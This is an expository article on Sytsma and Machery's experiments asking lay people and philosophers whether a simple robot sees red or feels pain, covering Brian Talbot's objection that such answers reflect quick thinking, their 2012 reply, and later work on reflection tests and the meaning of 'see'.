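# Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery's reply to Brian Talbot on folk intuitions and the hard problem of consciousness

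## The robot experiments of 2010 and the argument built on them

In 2009, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, two philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh, reported in "Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience" that people without philosophical training say that a simple robot sees red but deny that it feels pain. *Philosophical Studies* printed the paper in 2010, the year used in citations. Sytsma and Machery argued that this finding undercuts a common reason for believing in the hard problem of consciousness. In 2012, Brian Talbot objected that such survey answers are the wrong kind of evidence for that conclusion. Sytsma and Machery replied the same year in "On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions", with new arguments and three more experiments.

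### What is supposed to be obvious

A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is "something it is like" to be in it, a phrase that comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 work. Examples include seeing a ripe tomato, hearing a C sharp, feeling nausea and being depressed. Philosophers usually contrast these states with beliefs and desires, which need not feel like anything in particular. The grouping is less natural than it may seem to someone who has learned it. Stubbing a toe and seeing a tomato seem to have little in common, but philosophers group them because each has a felt quality, such as the painfulness of the pain or the redness the viewer sees.

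The hard problem, which David Chalmers named, is to explain why and how physical processes give rise to phenomenal consciousness. The neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrates it by asking how the salty taste of potato chips emerges from networks of neurons.

The hard problem exists only if phenomenal consciousness does, and many writers think the existence of phenomenal consciousness needs no argument. Chalmers calls it "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives". Daniel Stoljar opens a book on the subject by mentioning the "phenomenological obviousness" of conscious experience before turning to what is puzzling about it. In *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, Michał Wyrwa (2022) calls this idea the obviousness claim. It holds that anyone who has experiences can tell, without theory, that they are phenomenally conscious. On this view, ordinary people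 have the concept, perhaps tacitly, even if they don't know the technical term.

The words "without theory" matter because, as Sytsma points out in *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, the claim is hard to resist when it appeals to what everyone finds in common experiences, and it would lose that force if people first had to learn some philosophy to find it. Everyone agrees that potato chips taste salty and that wet dogs smell, but Sytsma adds that the claim also requires it to be obvious from the experience itself that the saltiness and the smell are qualities of a mental state. A defender might prefer a less demanding reading, on which only the taste is obvious and where to locate it is a further question. But Koch's puzzle is about qualities of mental states, so this weaker claim would need help from theory to produce it.

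### From corporations to a robot

If the obviousness claim is right, people with no training in philosophy should draw roughly the same distinction that philosophers draw. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported that they do. The researchers gave people ten sentences about the mental life of a company, Acme Corporation, and asked them to rate each one from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). People found it natural to say that Acme believes, intends or wants something, and much less natural to say that it feels pain or joy. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and do not apply it to groups.

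Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, offered a more mundane explanation. A corporation has no body of its own, so it cannot smile, laugh or wince. That alone might make talk of its joy sound odd, even to somebody with no concept of phenomenal consciousness. To test this, they gave the ten sentences to 51 people taking classes at Pittsburgh, and gave another 22 people a list of sentences about things Acme might do. The table compares some of their averages with those of Knobe and Prinz.

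| Acme Corporation… | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| is getting depressed | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| is building a new factory | not asked | 6.7 |
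| has insomnia | not asked | 2.0 |
| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | not asked | 1.2 |

The Pittsburgh participants' ratings for building a factory and eating a burrito differ by 5.5 points, a wider gap than the 4.2 points between believing and feeling pain, and people can see that companies don't eat without having a concept of phenomenal consciousness. The rating for an urge to advertise is also suggestive, because this is a supposedly phenomenal state that a company could act on, and the Pittsburgh participants rated it well above joy. But Knobe and Prinz's own participants rated it near the bottom, so it is weak evidence.

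Knobe and Prinz's second line of evidence was that people accepted that Acme "regrets its recent decision" (6.1) but not that it "is feeling regret" (2.8), as if the word "feeling" made the sentence about phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence says what the regret is about. When they moved the extra phrase to the other sentence, "is feeling regret about its recent decision" scored higher (3.9) than "regrets" alone (3.2), though the difference was not statistically significant. They then wrote a story in which a stockbroker explains how a slump in a company's activity would resemble depression, and ends by calling Acme either "depressed" or "feeling depressed". The 48 participants rated the two endings 4.1 and 4.0, so the word "feeling" seems to have had very little effect.

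Corporations are a poor way to test whether lay people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, so these results do not show that they lack it. Sytsma and Machery concluded that a good test needs a being that behaves as a human would in the same situation, so that differences in behavior cannot explain people's answers. The being must also be unlike a human in other respects, so that somebody with the concept would probably refuse to apply it. Acme fails the first condition. An android such as Data from *Star Trek* fails the second, because people would be inclined to treat it much as they treat a person. A simple robot that does not look human comes closer to meeting both.

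They proposed to check the choice by giving philosophers the same stories. Most philosophers have the concept and could be expected to use it, so if the stories are well built, philosophers should say that the human sees red and feels pain and that the robot does neither. Sytsma and Machery admitted that using a robot does not entirely remove their original worry, because people may still assume that a human can do things the robot cannot, even when the two descriptions match word for word.

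### Jimmy and the red box

In the main experiment of the 2010 paper, which ran online, participants read about either a robot called Jimmy or an ordinary human called Timmy. Some participants were philosophers, and the others were lay people, meaning those with little or no training in philosophy or consciousness studies.

In the stories about color, the agent's task is to pick out a red box from among red, blue and green ones and put it in front of the door, which the agent does. In the stories about pain, the red box gives the agent an electric shock, and the agent does not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?" (Timmy in the human versions) on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes").

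The stories are deliberately plain. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, by Sytsma, prints a revised version in full, with a blue box in place of the red one. Jimmy, a robot built at a state university, has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. He moves the correct box "with no noticeable difficulty", and does it again on three consecutive days after somebody has shuffled the boxes. Timmy, a normal undergraduate, does exactly the same. Readers are left to decide what, if anything, goes on inside either of them.

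Philosophers answered as Sytsma and Machery had expected. They were willing to say that Timmy saw red and felt pain, but unwilling to say either of Jimmy. Lay people tended to accept that Jimmy saw red but to deny that he felt pain.

A general willingness or reluctance to attribute mental states to robots can't explain why lay people said that Jimmy saw red but denied that he felt pain, because either attitude would have affected both answers in the same way. Something about the two states, or about these two states in a robot, must explain the difference.

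To find out why lay people treated pain and seeing red differently, Sytsma and Machery ran two similar follow-up studies, one on emotion and one on smell. Lay people tended to deny that the robot Jimmy felt anger, just as they had denied that he felt pain. Smell was a useful case because it is a sense, like sight, but many smells are pleasant or foul, unlike the color of a box. From the two studies, Sytsma and Machery concluded that lay people sort mental states by valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a state is for whoever is in it. On this account, lay people tend to deny that a simple robot feels pain or anger because both are unpleasant, but accept that it sees red because seeing red is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

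This explanation has not held up well. Sytsma recalls that a cultural platitude, that robots feel neither pain nor emotion, helped suggest it. But people who have absorbed that platitude from films and novels could give exactly these answers about pain and anger without sorting mental states in general by valence. Sytsma, who co-authored the account, also presented new evidence against it in *Revisiting the Valence Account* (2013), where he suggested that lay people think of both colors and pains as qualities of things outside the mind.

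The argument about the hard problem does not depend on the valence account, though. Sytsma describes the 2010 paper as having two aims. The negative aim was to cast doubt on the obviousness claim, and for that it is enough to show that lay people do not group mental states as philosophers do. The positive aim was to find out how lay people do group them, and the paper's answer could be wrong without affecting the negative argument.

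### The argument

Set out in steps, the negative argument runs as follows.

1. If phenomenal consciousness is obvious from experience, then lay people, who have experiences too, have at least a tacit concept of it.
2. If lay people have that concept, they will treat standard examples of phenomenally conscious states alike. In particular, they will treat seeing red and feeling pain alike when they judge whether a simple robot is in those states.
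3. Lay people do not treat the two alike. They tend to say that the robot sees red and to deny that it feels pain.
4. So phenomenal consciousness is not obvious from experience.
5. A common justification for thinking that there is a hard problem is that phenomenal consciousness obviously exists. That justification therefore loses its support.

Anyone who rejects the first step has to hold that something can be evident in everyone's experience without affecting how most people think about minds. That could be true, since people do overlook obvious things, but it is awkward for anyone who has written that we all know what consciousness is.

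The second step is easier to challenge, because one kind of experience can occur without the other. Some people are born unable to feel pain but see colors perfectly well. A lay person with a sound concept of phenomenal consciousness might suppose that Jimmy is like them, with visual experience but no pain. The philosophers' answers count somewhat against this reading. Philosophers have the concept, and they denied that Jimmy had either state, presumably because they thought that such a simple robot has no experiences at all. To maintain that lay people also have the concept, one has to add that they are much more willing than philosophers to attribute visual experience to a simple robot, but still unwilling to attribute pain to it. This seems a little strained, but answers to two questions about one robot can't rule it out.

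The third step is empirical, and Sytsma himself called the first results preliminary. Later studies have found the same pattern, including Sytsma and Ozdemir's cross-cultural study, *No Problem* (2019). Researchers disagree more about what the pattern means. The most common objection is that lay people may use "sees red" to mean only "detects red". Sytsma's *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (2018) discusses this objection.

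Even if all five steps hold, the argument removes only one reason for believing in phenomenal consciousness and leaves open whether there are others. A philosopher who reaches the hard problem through a theoretical argument, and who never claimed that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone, can accept every step. Sytsma does argue in his dissertation, *Phenomenal Consciousness as Scientific Phenomenon?* (2010), that science has failed to explain phenomenal consciousness because there is no such phenomenon, but that thesis needs separate support. Lay people can fail to recognize something that exists, so the robot experiments cannot show that phenomenal consciousness is unreal.

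"Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience" (2010) claims that lay people and philosophers conceive of subjective experience differently. The argument does not imply that lay people have no notion of an inner life.

The argument also leaves open whether robots see. Sytsma and Machery chose Jimmy because they expected people with the philosophers' concept to deny that he has any experiences. Lay people may be wrong about what goes on in Jimmy when he approaches the red box, but that wouldn't weaken the argument, which depends on how they classify seeing red and feeling pain.

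## Talbot's objection and the reply, 2011–2012

Sytsma and Machery treated lay people's answers about the robot Jimmy as evidence of what those people can tell about their own experience. Brian Talbot, a philosopher at the University of Colorado at Boulder, objected that the answers probably came from the wrong kind of thinking to be evidence of this. Sytsma and Machery posted a reply, *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, in April 2011. In 2012 the journal *Consciousness and Cognition* printed Talbot's article, a commentary by the philosopher Bryce Huebner, the reply, and a rejoinder by Talbot in a single issue.

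### Quick and reflective thinking

Many psychologists distinguish two kinds of thinking. System 1 is quick, automatic and more or less effortless, while System 2 is slow and reflective. Some authors, including Sytsma, call these the "low road" and the "high road". In two examples from *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, an educated adult can say at once what half of $100 is or which city has the Statue of Liberty. Long division, by contrast, takes most people some effort.

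The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of three short puzzles for which the two kinds of thinking tend to lead to different answers. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* reproduces one of them. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how many minutes do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets?

The correct answer is 5. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, each machine makes one widget in that time, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in the same five minutes. The answer 100 comes to mind first because it continues the pattern. The arithmetic is easy, and people go wrong mainly because they don't notice that their first answer needs checking. Psychologists therefore use the number of correct answers, from zero to three, to measure how readily a person checks a first reaction.

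### Talbot's argument

Talbot's objection applies a view about the intuitions philosophers often use to test theories, which he had set out in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy* (2009). He takes an intuition to be an experience in which something strikes a person as true without the person entirely knowing why. He excludes cases in which it seems true only because the person has consciously reasoned to it, since counting both that impression and the premises would count the same evidence twice. So intuitions must come at least partly from unconscious processes. Talbot wants psychologists to study these processes because introspection doesn't reach them and armchair argument can't rule out enough of the possible accounts of them.

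Talbot did not conclude that philosophers should give up intuitions. Perception also misleads people, but they know roughly when to expect it, for instance when they are very tired or have taken certain drugs. Nobody has comparable knowledge about intuitions, except on a few subjects, such as infinite sets, where they are known to mislead. Talbot thought that a better understanding of the processes behind intuitions would show when to trust them, and that they would be good evidence on some subjects and perhaps not on others.

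In 2012 he argued that the robot studies are a case where the answers are not good evidence. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who answer questions about Jimmy most likely do so with System 1.
2. System 1 would produce the same answers whether or not people are phenomenally conscious.
3. Answers that would be the same either way are no evidence about phenomenal consciousness.
4. So the survey answers are irrelevant to the hard problem, and judgments that do bear on it must come from System 2.

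The principle about evidence is sound. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the two probabilities are equal, then by Bayes' theorem the observation doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis. For example, a reading from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of the temperature.

The demand for System 2 judgments also depends on the assumption that those judgments would differ depending on whether people are phenomenally conscious. Some philosophers think that phenomenal consciousness has no effects on the physical world, including on what people say about it. On their view, people would give the same reflective answers whether or not they were phenomenally conscious, so Talbot's reasoning would rule out reflective judgments as well as quick ones. A defender of Talbot has to hold that phenomenal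 consciousness affects reflection but not quick judgment, which is a substantial claim about the mind that needs its own support.

Talbot's conclusion also falls short of refuting the argument he was attacking. Sytsma and Machery had used the survey to test the obviousness claim, not to show that phenomenal consciousness is unreal. To block their argument, Talbot needs to show that people would give the same answers whether or not phenomenal consciousness is *obvious*.

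That could still be so. Most people's first answer to the widget problem is 100, but they easily see why it is 5 once they stop to think. If lay people would recognize phenomenal consciousness just as easily on reflection, but didn't reflect when they read about Jimmy, then their answers would be weak evidence of what is obvious to them. This seems to be the best version of the objection, and it depends on whether the participants reflected and whether reflecting would have changed their minds.

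Huebner, who had run his own experiments on how people think about cyborgs and robots, discussed the contrast between the two kinds of thinking in a three-page commentary, *Reflection, reflex, and folk intuitions* (2012). Talbot later replied to Huebner and to Sytsma and Machery together.

### The three studies

In the empirical part of their reply, Sytsma and Machery tried to get lay people to reflect, or to pick out those who would, and then checked whether these people still said that the robot sees.

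Sytsma and Machery used the revised story, with the blue box, because comments from a few people in earlier testing suggested they took "sees red" to be a metaphor. They also removed wording that made Jimmy sound human, and added the repeat trials to reassure skeptical readers.

In one study, participants answered the question about Jimmy and then took the CRT. If "Jimmy saw blue" is a hasty reaction, like "100 minutes", people who are good at catching such reactions should give it less often. Most participants said that Jimmy saw blue, and Sytsma reports that their answers did not correlate with their CRT scores.

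How strongly the missing correlation counts against Talbot depends partly on the number of participants. Sytsma's later studies of Jimmy used between 85 and 127 people each, so 100 is a reasonable figure to assume. Suppose that better scorers are a little less inclined to say that Jimmy saw blue, with a correlation of 0.2 in size. A study of 100 people would find a statistically significant correlation, at the usual threshold, only about half the time, and a study of 50 a little over a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 190 people. A missing correlation in a study of this kind is therefore good evidence against a strong effect of reflectiveness, but poor evidence against a weak one.

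A larger sample would not remove the other difficulty. A good CRT score shows only that someone checked their answers to some arithmetic puzzles, and they may not have checked their answer about Jimmy. If nothing in the story prompts a second look, careful and careless readers will both give their first reaction, and the scores won't correlate with the answers. There would also be no correlation if everyone had reflected and come to agree.

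Sytsma and Machery's next study partly addresses this. They gave participants the CRT before the story, reasoning that it would put reflective people in a reflective frame of mind. Someone who has just caught a tempting mistake about widgets may well look for another in the next question. People who made every tempting mistake without noticing would have had no such warning, so it made sense to look separately at those who had done better. Sytsma and Machery classed anyone who solved at least one of the three puzzles as "high CRT", and most of this group said that Jimmy saw blue.

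One correct answer out of three is a generous standard for reflection. A person who solves only the widget puzzle has probably given the tempting answers to the other two, and so has reacted hastily more often than not. Even a correct answer may not show reflection. The British Psychological Society notes, in an account of later experiments, that some people reach it by quick thinking, and Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) point out that CRT scores partly measure skill with numbers. A stricter test would look only at people who solved all three puzzles. The lack of a correlation partly makes up for this, since it covers the whole range of scores, but those participants took the CRT afterwards and so had no prompt to reflect.

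For their last study, Sytsma and Machery used a technique from Adam Alter and colleagues, who had reported in 2007 that people reason more carefully about a problem when it is hard to read. Participants read the story on an extremely low-quality printout. Most also said that Jimmy saw blue. Psychologists have since disputed whether bad print has this effect.

Most people could say that Jimmy saw blue both before and after reflecting, even if reflection changed many answers. If 80% say so when they answer quickly and 60% say so after reflecting, they are a majority both times, but reflection has changed one answer in five. Ruling this out requires comparing people who read the bad printout with similar people who read a clear one. Sytsma describes the answers as effectively the same as before, but the 2010 participants had read a different version of the story, with a red box, so comparing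 their answers with the later ones is only a rough check.

### The missing question about pain

As Sytsma describes the three studies, he and Machery never asked participants whether Jimmy felt pain. So they tested only responses about seeing, though Wyrwa writes that the reply showed that more reflective responses do not change the results. The argument against the obviousness claim depends on people treating seeing and pain differently. If reflection led people to say that Jimmy feels pain as well, that difference would disappear.

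The omission is probably less damaging than it looks. In the 2010 study, philosophers and lay people agreed that Jimmy felt no pain but disagreed about whether he saw red. If reflection brings lay people closer to the philosophers, the change should appear in their answers about seeing, which Sytsma and Machery examined. For answers about pain to support the obviousness claim, reflection would have to make lay people more willing than philosophers to say that a simple robot feels pain. That is possible, but no one would expect a defender of the claim to predict it.

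According to the agency model of the philosophers Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols, people quickly and automatically classify a thing as an agent if it has a face, interacts with its surroundings or moves in a distinctive way, and are then inclined to attribute all sorts of mental states to it, including pain. Jimmy interacts and moves, so people's first inclination should be to say that he feels pain. Since lay people denied it, Fiala, Arico and Nichols infer that reflection had overridden that inclination. They also point out that participants in such surveys have time to think. If they are right, Talbot's assumption that the answers came from System 1 is false, at least for pain.

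However, people may not need to reflect to deny that robots feel pain. They may just be recalling the platitude that robots are unfeeling, which Fiala, Arico and Nichols themselves mention, and that can be as quick as recalling where the Statue of Liberty is. In another study, Sytsma and Machery found that lay people said the robot Jimmy saw blue but denied that he felt pain, whether or not he had a face with changing expressions on a monitor. This suggests that a face, one of the supposed triggers of quick attribution, has little influence on people's final answers. It doesn't show that participants reflected, because a face might not change an answer quickly recalled from a platitude either.

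Sytsma later conceded that the three studies do not prove that the 2010 participants had reflected. They may have answered quickly, and quick thinking may give the same answers as reflection. He still tentatively concluded that the original questions elicit reflective judgments. The agency model implies that quick and reflective judgments about robots differ. If they do, and if encouraging reflection does not change people's answers, then the original answers were probably reflective already.

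The concession barely weakens Sytsma and Machery's position. Talbot objects that reflective judgments are the ones that matter. If lay people give the same answers when they reflect, then how the 2010 participants arrived at theirs makes no difference to the obviousness claim. Sytsma and Machery need good evidence about reflective judgments, so the weaknesses of the three studies are more serious for them than any doubt about the original one.

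### What "obvious" means

In his 2012 rejoinder, *The irrelevance of dispositions and difficulty to intuitions about the "hard problem" of consciousness*, Talbot disputed the evidence from the CRT, which measures dispositions, and from the bad printout, which was meant to create difficulty.

Both are open to doubt for independent reasons. The psychologist Valerie Thompson, whose work Talbot cites, has suggested that people reconsider a first answer when it doesn't feel right and otherwise tend to keep it. If so, a disposition to reflect may make no difference until something feels wrong, and many readers will feel nothing wrong with saying that a robot with a video camera saw a blue box. As for difficulty, a reader may work hard to decipher smudged words without thinking any harder about Jimmy's mind.

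But it's not clear that the obviousness claim calls for reflection, and many statements of it suggest that it doesn't. Sytsma writes in *Attributions of Consciousness* (2014) that people who believe in phenomenal consciousness often rely on the claim that its existence is "simply obvious in ordinary perceptual experience". One author whom Wyrwa quotes praises the definition of consciousness as experience for being "completely obvious", and then asks what could be simpler. If "obvious" means that people recognize phenomenal consciousness immediately, their quick answers are a fair test, and Talbot's objection fails even if every participant in 2010 answered without reflecting.

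A defender of the claim might say instead that people have to pause and attend to their experience before its phenomenal character becomes obvious. A person may not notice the hum of a refrigerator for an hour, then find it obvious as soon as somebody mentions it. On this reading, the 2010 answers are weak evidence. So are the answers in the reply's three studies, because people can think carefully about a robot and a box without attending to their own experience. Arithmetic puzzles encourage people to check their reasoning rather than examine their experience.

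This is a better defense than a general appeal to System 2, but it limits what the defender can claim. If attention is enough, untrained people should recognize phenomenal consciousness when asked to attend. If they also need an argument, phenomenal consciousness is not obvious without theory. By Talbot's own reasoning from 2009, the fact that the conclusion seems true would then add no evidence. The believer in phenomenal consciousness would have to defend the argument's premises and could no longer say that everyone can see that the conclusion is true.

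Sytsma thinks the claim fails for both quick and reflective thinking. If the agency model is right, quick thinking leads people to attribute mental states to agents whether or not philosophers would call those states phenomenally conscious, so the distinction is not obvious in System 1 thinking. He takes his and Machery's experiments to show that it isn't obvious in System 2 thinking either. His conclusion about System 2 is less secure because it depends on the three studies and on the assumption that people reflecting on Jimmy would recall the relevant features of their own experience.

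A more direct test would ask lay people to look at something blue, attend to what seeing it is like, and only then say whether Jimmy saw blue and whether he felt pain. The instruction would be hard to write. Wyrwa points out that researchers have no established way to direct people's attention to phenomenal consciousness without teaching them the concept, and that answers from people who had just learned the concept could not show whether it had been obvious to them before.

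## Later tests of what lay people mean and how far they reflect

Sytsma and Machery tried to show that lay people who reflect still say the robot sees. In 2014 Fiala, Arico and Nichols argued that most people don't think the robot sees in the first place. The dispute has since been about how much lay people reflect when they answer and what they mean by "see".

### Five surveys about what the robot saw

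On the agency model, people deny that Jimmy, a robot, feels pain because reflection overrides a quick inclination to attribute many kinds of mental states to him. But if people conclude on reflection that a robot has no mind, they should also deny that Jimmy sees red, and in the 2010 study they did not.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols expected reflective people to resist attributing mental states to robots in general because of the platitude that robots feel neither pain nor emotion. Sytsma replied that this doesn't follow, because the platitude gives people no reason to deny that a robot sees. Fiala, Arico and Nichols also suspected that the 2010 participants said Jimmy saw red because the survey gave them no other way to say that he had processed information about the box.

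To test this, they gave people the 2010 story about either Jimmy or the human, Timmy, with green as the target color. Participants then chose every statement that seemed right from a list: the agent detected green, saw green, located the green box, identified the green box, or moved the red box, which was false and served as a check. Only 7 of 25 people (28%) chose "Jimmy saw green", while 16 of 28 (57%) chose "Timmy saw green".

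Timmy is an ordinary human who has just picked out a green box, yet 43% of people did not say that he saw green, and half did not say that he detected it. Sytsma suspected that the list of statements discouraged people from choosing these answers. "Saw green" and "detected green" name a color, while the other statements name a box. People who think that "see" and "detect" mean the same thing may also have chosen only "detected", which came first. The sample was small and included people with philosophical training.

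Sytsma ran four follow-ups with lay people, using the revised story with the blue box. The participant counts in the table include those who read about Timmy. The 55% and 69% figures follow from the significance tests Sytsma reports.

| Study | People | What changed | Chose "Jimmy saw…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | 53 | | 28% |
| Sytsma's first | 90 | lay people only, revised story | 42% |
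| Sytsma's second | 100 | "saw the blue box" and "detected the blue box" replaced "saw blue" and "detected blue" | about 55% |
| Sytsma's third | 85 | "saw" came first and "detected" fourth | a larger majority |
| Sytsma's fourth | 127 | no "detected" option | about 69% |

The rise from 28% to 42% was not statistically significant, but the rise from 28% to 55% was. In the last study, people could say that Jimmy had located and identified the box without saying that he saw it, but more than two thirds still said he saw it. So it seems unlikely that most people say "saw" only because they have no other way to describe his success.

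However, the studies don't show that people mean more by "saw" than "detected". Sytsma himself suggests that people treat the two words as synonyms here, so "Jimmy saw the blue box" may mean only that Jimmy detected it. People were also less willing to say that the robot saw than that the human did. In the first follow-up, 67.5% chose "Timmy saw blue" for the human, compared with 42% for Jimmy, the robot.

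### Whether the reply's methods prompt reflection

In their reply to Talbot, Sytsma and Machery used a badly printed story and the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to prompt or measure reflection. Later research casts doubt on both methods.

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled Alter's original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. They report that people in the original experiment solved an average of 1.90 CRT puzzles in clear print and 2.45 in poor print. In the pooled data, the averages were almost the same, at 1.43 for clear print and 1.42 for poor print, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Poor print slowed people down slightly but did not help them under any of the conditions the researchers examined.

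Alter and colleagues had also reported that poor print helps people judge syllogisms, which are short logical arguments. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found no such benefit in 2018. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, gives the difference as −0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the original. However, *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) reports that poor print made people's choices depend less on how the options were worded, though some of its tests found no reliable effect. Still, the people who read about Jimmy on a bad printout probably reflected little more than they would have on a good one.

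The CRT is also a rather poor measure of reflection. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, describe an earlier study in which people thought aloud while solving the puzzles. For 77% of correct answers, the first answer people considered was already right, so they had no tempting mistake to overcome. For 39% of the tempting wrong answers, people reconsidered their first response but still got the puzzle wrong. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor scores may come from rational thinking.

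The quick correct answers are a problem for the study in which participants took the CRT before reading about Jimmy, because someone who got a puzzle right immediately had no particular reason to become more careful.

Byrd and colleagues found that a verbal version of the test measured reflection better. One of its questions asks what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, though first is tempting. In two studies with 201 people, 19% to 31% of responses to the verbal test broke the expected link between reflecting and answering correctly, compared with 39% to 77% for the mathematical test. The robot studies would therefore be worth repeating with verbal puzzles.

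### Whether reflection changes judgments

Even if their methods were weak, Sytsma and Machery may have been right that reflection makes little difference. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), including Machery, tested this idea on other philosophical cases in *On Second Thought*, using five experiments with more than 1,800 people.

The researchers encouraged reflection in four ways. They made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering and promised others double pay for a correct answer. Some participants learned in advance that they would have to explain their answers, and others first solved a mathematical puzzle. A control group answered in the usual way.

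In one case, Wanda reads the time from a clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Most philosophers say she doesn't know the time, but many lay people say she does. The other cases concerned whether someone can know something without believing it, whether people attribute knowledge differently when a side effect is bad, and whom a name refers to. If lay people disagree with philosophers because they answer hastily, encouraging them to reflect should bring their answers closer to those of philosophers.

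Encouraging people to reflect did not bring their answers closer to those of philosophers. Only two of the 18 comparisons with a control group showed any sign of an effect, and in both the encouraged group agreed less with philosophers. People who took longer to answer, or who said they enjoyed analytic thinking, gave much the same answers as everyone else. The experiments could reliably detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

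Nick Byrd's 2025 paper *Reflection-philosophy order effects and correlations across samples* bears more directly on the reply because it includes cases from the philosophy of mind and varies whether people take a reflection test before or after judging them. Taking the test first did not change people's judgments about ten thought experiments, but judging the thought experiments first improved their test scores. This suggests that philosophical questions can themselves prompt reflection. If so, the 2010 participants may have reflected without being encouraged to, as Fiala, Arico and Nichols supposed.

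Reflective people do answer some philosophical questions differently. In the 2025 paper, people with better reflection scores were more likely to deny that a belief that is true and justified only by accident counts as knowledge. But reflection may not cause these differences. *Great minds do not think alike* reports two earlier studies by Byrd, with 1,299 people in total. Most of the correlations between reflection scores and philosophical views disappeared after he controlled for factors such as numeracy, personality and philosophical training.

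These studies make it less likely that lay people would change their minds about Jimmy if they just thought harder. They don't rule it out, because none of Kneer and colleagues' cases concerns consciousness, and their experiments didn't test more demanding kinds of reflection. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, for example, holds that considered judgments come from a dialogue in which somebody asks for reasons and varies the example. Such a dialogue might lead people to notice something about their own experience that they would miss in a survey.

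### What people mean by "see"

The ambiguity objection is that lay people and philosophers may have answered different questions. Reuter explains in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that "see red" can mean having a visual experience of red, or only using visual information to tell red apart from other colors. A robot with a camera can plausibly do the second without having any experience. If lay people understood "see red" in the second sense but took "feel pain" to be about experience, they could have the philosophers' concept and still give the answers they gave.

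The average ratings from 2010 (out of 7), which Wyrwa reports, lend the objection some support.

| | Lay people | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Timmy saw red | 5.98 | 5.90 |
| Timmy felt pain | 6.15 | 6.44 |
| Jimmy saw red | 5.15 | 3.48 |
| Jimmy felt pain | 2.54 | 2.02 |

Like lay people, philosophers rated Jimmy higher for seeing red than for feeling pain. Their averages differ by about 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 for lay people. Philosophers have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, so a difference between the two ratings is not enough to show that someone lacks the concept. Perhaps some philosophers also took "see" to mean "detect". Lay people's average for seeing red is above the midpoint of the scale and philosophers' average is below it, which is better evidence for Sytsma and Machery.

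The XPhi Replicability Project, which repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, again found that lay people were more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red, so the difference between the groups is real. But because the replication used the same phrase as the original study, it can't settle what people mean by that phrase.

Sytsma has argued that the 2010 participants could have expressed the view that Jimmy only detected red, either by choosing a rating near the middle of the scale or by explaining their answers. If many had meant only that Jimmy processed information, Sytsma would have expected their explanations to mention it, but the explanations did not. This is some evidence against the objection, but people who ordinarily use "see" to mean "detect" may not have thought they needed to explain that.

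Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, raised the further doubt that asking whether a robot sees red may make sense only to people who already think the robot has experiences. He therefore described to participants "experiencers", which have an inner life, and contrasted them with things such as thermostats and bread machines. He concluded that lay people do have a concept of the qualities of experience but think of these qualities as physical.

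In his 2018 paper on the ambiguity objection, Sytsma argues that Peressini's results do not undermine the 2010 conclusion. One difficulty is that Peressini's description told participants that there is something it is like to be each of us. Wyrwa, drawing on earlier work by Sytsma, points out that the study therefore tested how people use a concept they had just learned.

In a 2019 study, Sytsma and Ozdemir changed the verb, asking some participants whether the agent was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". Participants still tended to say that the robot was experiencing red but not pain, and the average rating for "experiencing red" did not differ significantly from that for "seeing red".

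This is probably the best answer to the ambiguity objection so far, since "experience" is the word philosophers use. But ordinary people may use it differently. Reuter cites a study by Sytsma and Eugen Fischer, which found that the word has a different meaning in everyday English. A company can experience delays, for instance, without feeling anything. Reuter suggests that people might answer differently about colors in dreams or hallucinations, where there is no colored object to detect.

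### Colors in objects and pains in bodies

If lay people aren't just using "see" to mean "detect", there must be another reason why they treat red and pain differently. In 2013, Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan tested Sytsma and Machery's original explanation, valence (whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant), with two experiments on whether a simple robot smells things and feels emotions. They found that people's answers depended on what they assumed about the robot's function, not on valence. Buckwalter and Phelan concluded that the answers reflect how people think of robots more than how they think of experience.

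Sytsma later proposed that people think of colors as being in objects and pains as being in bodies. On this view, people say that Jimmy saw red because the red box was there for him to see. They deny that he felt pain because they don't think there was any pain in his metal body to feel.

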